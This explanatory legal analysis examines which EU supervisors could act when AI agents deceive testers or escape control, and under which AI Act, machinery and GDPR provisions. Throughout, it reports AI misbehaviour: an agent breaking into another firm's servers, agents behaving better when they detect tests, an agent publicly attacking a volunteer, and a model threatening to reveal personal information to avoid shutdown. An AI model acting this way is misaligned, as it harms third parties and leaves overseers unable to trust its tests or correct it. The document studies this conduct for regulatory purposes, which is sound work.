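# Product-safety and fundamental-rights supervisors and the risk of losing control of AI

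## The supervisors and the risk

Most of the public bodies that supervise artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union originally did other work. Some keep unsafe products off the market, and others protect rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gave many of these bodies new duties and added a central supervisor for part of the field, the European Commission's AI Office. A supervisor here is any public body that checks compliance with a law and can act on breaches. Each supervisor has a mandate, which is the set of harms, actors and powers that a law assigns to it.

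Suppose a company gives a routine task to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on other systems, with little human intervention. While doing it, the agent breaks into the computers of an unrelated firm. Nobody is harmed. The police can look for a culprit, but no person ordered the break-in. Whose job is it to find out why the agent did it, and to make the company change the agent? A product inspector would want to know which product was dangerous, and to whom. A data protection authority would ask whose data was taken, but the agent took no personal data.

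Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when an AI agent from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's power to demand access to the most advanced models was still days away.

### Loss of control and deception

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A simple example is an agent that gets out of the closed environment where its developer was running it. The loss can be brief and partial (staff notice after an hour and shut the agent down) or, in the worst case, permanent.

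Deceptive behaviour is conduct by an AI system that gives its overseers a false picture of what it does or can do. For example, an agent might switch off the log of its own actions and then report that the log is running. The definition does not require that the system meant to mislead anyone. The practical problem for a supervisor is the same either way, because much of its work consists of reading a company's documents and test results, which can be wrong even if nobody at the company lied.

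Politicians have begun to treat both as present problems. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans that summer. At least one supervisor, the European Commission, also regards loss of control as part of its remit. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control alongside chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most advanced models must address, but does not define the term.

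### Two traditions

Under product safety law, legislators set requirements for a product, and the manufacturer has to show that the product meets them before selling it, in some cases through an independent testing body. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and places it on the market, which in EU law means making it available there for the first time. From then on, a market surveillance authority can check it. In *Market surveillance*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes how officials take samples of products, read technical documents such as the declaration of conformity, follow up complaints, and impose measures where they find a breach.

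The great advantage of this method is that inspectors can act before anyone is injured. If they find a faulty charger, they can have the whole line withdrawn. But the method works best on a finished article with a known use. The AI Act retains this idea as "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An engineer can test a lift against its intended purpose, but it is harder to test an agent that will attempt almost anything a customer types. The agent's instructions for use will not cover actions such as breaking into a stranger's server.

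Fundamental-rights law starts from an affected person. A data protection authority takes up the case when someone's data ends up where it should not, and an equality body does so when an employer turns someone down because of her origin. This approach catches harm that a product test can miss, because a system may work exactly as its maker planned and still treat people unlawfully. In 2026, EU legislators gave the example of risk-scoring tools for permit applications, whose biases can shut certain groups out of public services. But the approach depends on there being people affected by the treatment, and in the break-in there may be none.

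Article 1 of the AI Act lists safety and fundamental rights together. In the 2024 text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *EU AI Act*, the purpose is to improve the internal market while ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". The same sentence also lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The 2026 amendments did not change that sentence. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows only one change to the article, in a later line about support for innovation that now also mentions somewhat larger companies.

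The Act's aims come from both product safety and fundamental rights, but its methods of enforcement come from product safety. Under Article 74, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to AI, and that regulation's references to products include AI systems. (The European Commission's *Article 74*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the current wording.) So a provider of a high-risk system has to treat discrimination roughly as a toy maker treats sharp edges, as a hazard to find and reduce before sale. Article 1 does not list loss of control separately, so it has to be treated as a threat to one of the interests that Article 1 does list.

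### Systems and models

Who supervises a given piece of AI depends first on whether it is a system or a model. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

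An AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent, combines a trained model with an interface, instructions and a set of tools. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The rules for models include extra duties where a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Only the Commission, through the AI Office, supervises models. Supervision of systems was mainly national, but the Commission had a role where the same company made both the model and the system. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, expanded that role. Article 75, as rewritten by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive authority to supervise two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate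 group, developed both. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The first group has exceptions, and national authorities keep these:

- AI related to products that have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves, within limits;
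- systems for the administration of justice.

Together with Article 74, this gives the following division.

| What needs supervising | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems from the model's own provider or its corporate group, apart from the exceptions | AI Office |
| Systems in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Usually the national authority for that product |
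| High-risk AI that financial firms use in their services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| Other high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | Data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions |
| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other systems | The market surveillance authority that each state designates |

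The table omits fundamental-rights authorities because, in that role, they enforce their own laws rather than the AI Act. Article 77 lets them obtain documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. One office can hold both roles. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) noted that several states have made their data protection authority a competent authority under the Act, beyond the areas where the Act requires this. Where a state has not, its data protection authority still protects fundamental rights.

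Which authority handles the break-in now depends mainly on how the companies involved are related, and little on what the agent did. If OpenAI offers an agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a start-up builds the agent on a model it rents from OpenAI, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If an unrelated company merely uses OpenAI's agent, a national authority still supervises that company's conduct, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers users only when they belong to the provider's corporate group.

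A fault in an agent's behaviour may come from the model, the tools around it or the way a customer set it up, and often nobody will know which at the start. Before the Omnibus, the law firm CMS predicted trouble at this boundary in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* and named agents as the difficult case. The Omnibus lets a national authority ask the AI Office to investigate if it has good reason to suspect a breach by a provider the Office supervises. The Office must state within four months whether it will act, which is a long time if the agent is still running.

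### How many supervisors there are

A much-repeated figure comes from the title of the CMS article. The article's text adds a count of 208 fundamental-rights authorities, and the two figures are not equally reliable.

The figure of 2,000 appears to come from lists made for other purposes. The chapter of the EU's general product regulation on the *Organisation, activities and obligations of market surveillance authorities* requires every state to tell the Commission which bodies inspect which products, whether or not AI is involved. The Commission publishes the results, and CMS refers to these lists, counting 38 product categories. The same body can appear many times. In the European Commission's *List of national market surveillance authorities by sector* (2026), the French medicines agency appears under both medical devices and cosmetics. Germany has 22 entries under medical devices alone,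 most of them regional ministries. The list also includes Switzerland and Türkiye, which are not in the EU. Some categories, such as cosmetics, tobacco and crystal glass, are not covered by the product laws that the AI Act lists. CMS mentions the Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira as holders of the new powers.

So 2,000 is better read as a rough count of entries than as the number of bodies with AI work to do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that tracks designations under the Act, found that by 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 states had designated both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority (which appoints the independent testing bodies) that the Act requires. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated none. Cyprus chose a single body and Ireland chose fifteen.

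The figure of 208 is more reliable, because CMS gives a count for each country and the counts add up to the total. The total also changes over time. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, counted 210 authorities in 25 states in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's country figures for June 2026 add up to 213. Belgium, Germany and Spain have 20 each, while Hungary and Latvia have one each.

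The kinds of bodies that states chose are more telling than either total. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the national designations, found that governments relied more on existing institutions than on new ones. In Lithuania the break-in would go to the communications regulator, and in Hungary to the minister for enterprise development. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency, whose staff can at least recognise an intrusion. Few governments are likely to have had runaway agents in mind when they chose, and an authority's existing work will probably affect what it notices.

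### Which rules apply, and from when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the guide to member states' duties in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules only on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office and national authorities also started to enforce the Act's prohibitions and its new transparency rules.

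The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and a year later to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Union said in the preamble that it did this because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

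The postponement leaves national authorities less well equipped than the AI Office. If the agent in the break-in runs on a general-purpose model, the AI Office has model rules in force and the power to enforce them. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a national authority dealing with the start-up that built the agent has mainly the prohibitions and the transparency rules, neither of which was written with break-ins in mind. The prohibitions cover practices such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly, and the transparency rules require chatbots to identify themselves and creators to label deepfakes.

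## What the law counts as a risk

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority can open a case against an AI agent only if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. An action that nobody asked for is not enough on its own. What counts as a risk depends on three definitions from two laws. The AI Office has a further, much wider definition for models.

### Risk to whom

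Article 3(2) of the Act, as AGORA reproduces it, defines risk as an engineer would, as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. A risk can therefore exist before anything has gone wrong, and a rare disaster can count as much as a frequent nuisance. The definition does not specify who or what suffers the harm, but it does require a possible harm, so an agent's disobedience counts only for the harm it might lead to.

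Deception matters here because it distorts estimates of how likely harm is. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept in one of every 50 real jobs, but in only one of every 5,000 test runs, because it behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Each deletion does the same harm in both settings, but the testers' estimate of the risk is a hundred times too low. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act handles agents, cites some evidence of such behaviour, from research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. Under Article 3(2), such deception is not itself a harm, but an authority that relies on the test results will underestimate future harm.

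*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the European Union's general market surveillance law, gives the next definition in Article 3(19). A product presents a risk if it could adversely affect certain interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The interests are health and safety, both in general and at work, consumer protection, the environment, public security and other public interests that product legislation protects. An agent that enters strangers' servers would seem to qualify easily, because it threatens public security in a way that is not acceptable for a coding tool. The regulation also has a category of "serious risk" that calls for rapid intervention and expressly includes risks whose effects are not immediate. This would cover a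 fault that spreads through many customers' systems before anyone notices it.

Article 79(1) of the AI Act adopts this definition but narrows it. In the text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, an AI system counts as a product presenting a risk only "in so far as" it presents risks to the health, safety or fundamental rights "of persons". This leaves out public security, consumer protection and the environment.

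How much this limits an authority depends on how broadly it can interpret fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, communications and personal data, and a lawyer could argue that a break-in at a company's server interferes with at least one of them. The wording slightly supports this argument, because Article 79(1) refers to "persons", whereas Article 6(3), which exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Companies may therefore count under Article 79(1). But the authority would have to treat a failure of control as an interference with property. The argument also fails when the agent doesn't break into anyone else's system, for example when it copies itself to a spare server that its own developer rents.

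Some less serious misbehaviour fits Article 79(1) better than a break-in does. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The victim is identifiable, and the law protects that person's reputation and private life.

The narrow wording also affects what evidence is recorded. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and one purpose of the logs is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk as defined in Article 79(1). Two further purposes are monitoring by the provider and by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), so a careful provider may log more. But a provider that follows the first purpose strictly has no reason to record cases where an agent oversteps its bounds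 without causing harm.

### A risk without a breach

Once an authority has reason to suspect a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act's requirements. It can demand corrections if it finds a breach, but there can be a breach only if a requirement applies to the system. *Recital 157*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the systems for which legislators intended the procedure: high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules. An ordinary coding agent is usually none of these, so an authority could establish that the agent endangers people and still find no requirement in the Act to enforce.

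Article 82 lets the authority demand measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The last phrase restores much of what Article 79(1) leaves out, and it would easily cover public security. However, the Omnibus postponed both the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Since Article 82 covers only those systems, it is hard to see how an authority could use it before December 2027.

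Articles 79 and 82 leave some risks uncovered. Article 79 applies to any AI system but protects a short list of interests, while Article 82 protects a longer list but applies to few systems. For example, a coding agent that enters an outside server without taking anything can fall outside both.

American product law is narrower still. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury" from consumer products, and it defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Like "beyond what is reasonable and acceptable" in the EU regulation, the word "unreasonable" allows for some danger in a useful product. But the Act has no counterpart to the EU's fundamental rights, so it does not cover an intrusion that injures nobody.

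### Systemic risk

For general-purpose models the Act has a different test. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health or safety, fundamental rights, public security or "the society as a whole".
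- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

This definition again covers public security, and because it also refers to society, the AI Office does not have to find an injured person. A break-in may meet the condition about spreading even though it is a single event. If the agent broke in because of a tendency in its model, every product built on that model may have the same tendency. On that reading, a single incident can be evidence of a risk that has already spread.

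Recital 110, in the preamble, gives examples of systemic risk. They include models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent (whether a system pursues what people want from it). Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own. Still, Recital 110 makes it difficult for a provider to argue that legislators never considered loss of control.

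The first condition is the most restrictive. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise it in connection with discrimination, because a biased model can do widespread damage while being far from the frontier, and the systemic-risk rules then do not apply. The same objection applies to control. A company can give an older, cheaper model access to its payment system and leave it running overnight. The danger then comes more from the model's permissions than from any exceptional capability. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that choice. The same page describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

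### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The term "loss of control" appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code describes it as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The description does not require anyone to be harmed or any damage to occur.

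Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code requires a provider whose model poses systemic risk to look for such risks in two ways. The provider has to examine the model's capabilities and how they are likely to appear in use. Regardless of the results, it also has to assess loss of control and the three other risks in the Commission's notice. The sources of risk it has to consider include a model's capability to evade human oversight, weak oversight in general, and collusion with other AI systems.

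The provider then tests the model under realistic conditions, including with the tools and software that turn it into an agent. Testing isolated answers is not enough, because a model that answers individual questions harmlessly may still go wrong late in a long task. Finally, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back until better safeguards are in place.

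The Code gives much less detail on how to keep control. Gardhouse and colleagues found few specific requirements on overseeing agents and no discussion of model-level emergency stops. The Code does mention emerging techniques for making a model's reasoning easier to read and for preventing it from bypassing safeguards. A supervisor can therefore ask whether a company assessed loss of control, and can criticise a poor assessment, but will find it harder to show that a particular safeguard was inadequate.

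Accounts of the Code's legal force also differ. Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with it creates a presumption of conformity, which would shift the burden of argument onto the AI Office. But the European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that codes of practice grant no such presumption, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company may also ignore the Code and comply with the Act in some other way. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code mainly makes it very hard to leave loss of control out of that assessment.

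### What the high-risk rules expect

National authorities have no equivalent term. For high-risk systems, they will instead rely on Articles 9 (risk management), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy and robustness). The Omnibus postponed these articles without changing their wording. Its preamble lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, so legislators evidently believe the existing text is enough to address it.

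Many agents will never come under these articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent by the rules they trigger. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk. One that writes and deploys software mainly faces transparency duties and, depending on the product, cybersecurity law, even though it may have far more opportunity to do damage. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would bring in more agents. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses across its materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest such uses.

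Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It then considers foreseeable misuse and adds whatever it learns from monitoring after sale. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. The process works well if someone can list the main ways the system might fail, but for agents that list is very long. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer, and tried to contact the security team when staff told it that it was a computer program. Gardhouse and colleagues use the experiment to argue that even careful developers could not have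 foreseen what customers would get the agent to do.

They also object that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Harms that emerge from an agent's interactions with the outside world may fall outside that scope. The text is less rigid than this criticism suggests, because the provider has to keep feeding its monitoring data back into the process. An unexpected harm should therefore be treated as a foreseeable risk afterwards, though only once it has affected someone.

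Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". That state is easy to picture for a machine tool, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that has placed half of a set of orders and sent several emails may not have one, because some of those actions cannot be undone. The longer study adds that an automatic shutdown works only if engineers can specify its triggers in advance, and that agents may act too fast for people to follow. It also finds that the Act requires the provider to specify oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the customer to put them into practice.

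Under Article 15, high-risk systems have to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where there may be no such answer because fairness, efficiency and local policy conflict. Robustness comes closer to covering loss of control, but the article describes it mainly as resistance to errors and faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude read in a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. No component had failed, so a backup would have made no difference. The security paragraph concerns outsiders who tamper with the AI system, so it does not cover an AI system that itself breaks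 into other systems.

Nannini and colleagues start from similar difficulties but conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. They do not have extreme scenarios in mind, and dismiss systems that change their own goals free of human control as science fiction. If they are right, much of the criticism of Article 14 shows that providers are failing to comply, not that the law is inadequate. A provider that cannot build a working stop button has failed to meet a legal requirement, and the authority can act on that failure. Whether an impossible requirement becomes a ban or a gap in the law depends partly on political will, because the authority would have to keep a popular product off the market for a defect that most of its competitors share. The argument is most convincing for agents that make irreversible decisions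 about people. It does not apply to coding agents and others outside the high-risk category.

### A product law that names autonomy

Product legislation can regulate autonomy directly. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine should also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

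Other clauses deal with problems that AI researchers would recognise. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone has given the stop command. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that they can show an authority that they have complied. For an AI agent, the obvious counterpart to a movement space would be a list of the accounts, servers and tools that it may use. Engineers can write such a list, and inspectors can check the agent's logs against it.

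The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so autonomy is not a hazard in itself. A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. A warehouse robot that leaves its area breaches the rule if it could run someone over, but the rule probably does not apply if the robot could hurt nobody. Similarly, the manufacturer's risk assessment covers self-evolving behaviour only as far as the evolution is intended and foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

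Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It could combine the Act's protection of fundamental rights with the machinery law's plain limits on what a system may do. But it could also copy the weaknesses of the Act's Articles 14 and 15 into the machinery law, which is clearer without them.

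### Three behaviours

Three hypothetical cases help show how the definitions differ. In the first, a coding agent built on one of the most advanced models misleads its testers about what it can do. In the second, the same agent later enters an outside company's server, looks around and leaves without doing harm. In the third, a hospital uses an agent based on a less advanced model to schedule treatment, and the agent departs from its task by reordering the waiting list, so that some patients are treated too late.

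| Definition | Misleads its testers | Enters a server without harm | Delays treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk, AI Act Article 3(2) | Only through the harm that it may conceal | Yes, if harm was a real possibility | Yes |
| Product presenting a risk, Regulation 2019/1020 | Only if the concealed behaviour threatens a listed interest | Probably, through public security | Yes |
| AI system presenting a risk, Article 79(1) | Only if the concealed behaviour threatens health, safety or rights | Doubtful; depends on whose rights it affects | Yes |
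| Compliant system presenting a risk, Article 82 | No; the agent is not high-risk | No; the agent is not high-risk | Only if the system is high-risk |
| Systemic risk, Article 3(65) | Probably, if the tendency comes from the model | Probably, if the tendency comes from the model | Probably not |
| Loss of control, Code of Practice | Yes, as a source of the risk | Yes, if people could not reliably direct or stop it | Not under the Code's duties, which cover models with systemic risk |
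| Risk of injury, US Consumer Product Safety Act | No | No | An injury, but probably not from a consumer product |

Of the three cases, national authorities are best placed to deal with the hospital agent, which is the most ordinary. The patients' health is at stake, so the agent presents a risk under Article 79(1) whatever caused it to reorder the list. The authority may still struggle to find a breach. A system that triages emergency patients is high-risk under the Act's Annex III, but one that only books routine appointments may not be, in which case neither the oversight rules nor Article 82 would apply.

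With the coding agent, by contrast, the AI Office can treat both the deception and the intrusion as signs of a systemic risk, if it can connect them to the model. A national authority would have to predict what the agent might do next and to whom, largely from the provider's own tests. In the first case, the agent has already made the results of those tests misleading.

The hospital case also shows that whether the authority gets involved depends heavily on luck. If the agent had reordered the list but every patient had been treated in time, the staff would have lost control of the schedule just as completely. The authority could still argue that the next departure might hurt someone, because the definitions cover potential harm. But it would first have to hear about the departure, and a hospital has little reason to report one that harmed nobody.

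## What data protection and equality bodies can do

The patients in the hospital example could also turn to bodies that do not depend on the AI Act's definitions of risk. If the agent read their medical records, the data protection authority can open a case under data protection law. If it moved patients of one ethnic origin down the list, an equality body may be able to take up the matter. Indirect discrimination under EU law does not require intent, so nobody has to explain why the agent reordered the list if the new order puts one group at a disadvantage that the hospital cannot justify.

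Where someone's rights are at stake, Article 77 of the AI Act helps both kinds of body find out what the agent did.

### Documents under Article 77

The Omnibus rewrote the first paragraph of Article 77 of the AI Act. The current wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, covers national bodies that supervise or enforce EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Such a body may ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act, if it needs the material to fulfil its mandate within the limits of its jurisdiction. The authority must then grant access without undue delay, first getting the material from the provider or deployer if necessary.

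Each state had to publish a list of its qualifying bodies by 2 November 2024. Italy and Hungary had still not done so in May 2025, according to *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The wording of Article 77 left states some freedom in deciding which bodies qualify. In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2025), a legal commentary on the original text, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler asked whether the article covers only bodies set up under EU law or any body that safeguards a right in the EU Charter.

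Ireland took the broad view, with nine bodies. The Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act* lists the Data Protection Commission and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), along with the electoral commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces. Austria's government mentions consumer protection, child protection and media supervision among the relevant fields in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*. A misbehaving agent could concern any of these bodies, but each would examine only the behaviour that affects its own field.

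The 2024 version of the article covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler regretted this because other AI can violate rights too. The Omnibus removed the limit, but it also put the market surveillance authority between rights bodies and companies, whereas the original text had not specified whom a body must ask. While the change was still a proposal, the Irish commission warned in IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that the authority would become a gatekeeper who might delay or filter information. The preamble to the final law, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), partly addresses this concern by confirming that rights bodies keep whatever power they already have to question companies directly.

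Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed the extensive investigative powers of data protection authorities, whereas the older equality directives specified none for equality bodies. Two directives from 2024 should narrow this gap by requiring states to give equality bodies access to the documents they need for a discrimination inquiry. As IHREC stresses, states must also give them adequate staff, money and technical resources.

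The wider scope of Article 77 gives these bodies only limited help with agents. They can request documents that exist because of the AI Act, but the Act requires detailed technical documentation and logs mainly for high-risk systems. A body that asks about an ordinary coding agent may receive almost nothing. Even for high-risk systems, the duty to keep these records does not apply before December 2027.

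It is also unclear how the article works when the AI Office supervises the agent. The Omnibus gives the Office the powers and responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for such systems, so a rights body can argue that the Office must answer its requests. But the new Article 75a allows the Office to use information it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. A company might therefore object if a data protection authority relied on that information in a privacy case.

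### Asking for a test

If the body cannot tell from the documents whether someone has infringed EU law on fundamental rights, it can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. It must give reasons, and it can still request tests only for high-risk systems. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and with the "close involvement" of the body that asked.

Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that the article does not restrict the type of test. If the hospital's agent counts as high-risk, an equality body could propose giving it pairs of patient records that differ only in ethnic origin and comparing their places on the list. IHREC wanted rights bodies to take part in every stage of testing. Draft official guidance had described close involvement more modestly, as consultation on the test plan, a contact person and a share of the results. The level of involvement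 matters because a general accuracy test could miss discrimination.

A test under Article 77 is meant to establish whether an infringement has already occurred, so a rights body cannot use it to explore what an agent might do with more freedom. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test could also mislead an equality body, as it could its developer.

Article 77 does not let the body fine the company or withdraw the agent. It can do so only if its own law allows it. A data protection authority can order changes, while an equality body may be able to support a victim in court or issue a decision, depending on the country. The body can also pass its findings to the market surveillance authority, because the amended article obliges them to cooperate and exchange information. It must keep the material confidential, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that this may stop it from sharing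 important information with civil society groups.

All of this depends on the body knowing that there is something to ask about. The two scholars found no duty on providers to alert fundamental-rights authorities, and feared that the new powers would remain hypothetical. The Act does require market surveillance authorities to inform them in some cases, such as when a market surveillance authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights. IHREC asked for referrals before an authority decides to open a formal evaluation. Even then, someone would have to recognise that the agent's behaviour raises a question of rights.

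### The GDPR as a tool against agents

A data protection authority can often do more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, than under the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves the GDPR in force. An authority can therefore use its GDPR powers before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, whether or not an agent is high-risk.

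Suppose a company lets an AI agent answer its customers' emails, and the agent opens personnel files unrelated to its task and sends some of them to a customer. The company is the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Several GDPR duties apply in this case.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the safeguards work. An authority could ask why an email agent had access to personnel files. The same article obliges the controller to ensure that people under its authority handle personal data only on its instructions. This is close to a rule against agents exceeding their task, but it applies to "any natural person", which includes employees but not AI agents. For an agent, the authority would have to rely on the general security duty.

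Data protection by design, under Article 25, requires the controller to build safeguards into the processing and, by default, to use only the data needed for each purpose. For an agent, this means narrow permissions. Nannini and colleagues see a similar need in cybersecurity and want engineers to enforce access limits outside the generative model. If an agent's account has no access to personnel files, the model cannot open them even if it disregards an instruction to leave them alone.

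Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins. The assessment must describe the processing, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond, can take up to six more in complex cases, and may prohibit the processing. This consultation is the closest thing in the GDPR to an inspection before launch. Its weakness is that the controller decides whether the remaining risk is high, often based on its own tests.

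Article 22 protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. One exception is explicit consent, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rule would help a customer whose account an agent closes without reason, but not when an agent sabotages its developer's tests, because the agent has made no decision about a person.

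Article 58's most drastic tool lets an authority limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. For an email agent, a ban on processing personal data amounts to a ban on the agent. The authority does not have to explain the agent's behaviour, because the principle of accountability requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If an agent has falsified its logs, the controller may be unable to demonstrate this, and the authority can act on that failure without first proving deception.

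### Where personal data runs out

All of these powers depend on someone processing personal data. Personal data includes names, email addresses and often the IP addresses in a server's logs, and merely consulting such data counts as processing. The GDPR will therefore often apply when an agent enters a stranger's server and looks through its contents, even if it copies nothing.

It can still be hard to say who is responsible. The agent's operator may argue that it never chose to process the data on that server. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain answerable for data protection when they use agents. But a break-in also raises questions about the victim, which had its own duty to protect the data. Privacy investigators may spend more time on how the agent got in than on why it tried.

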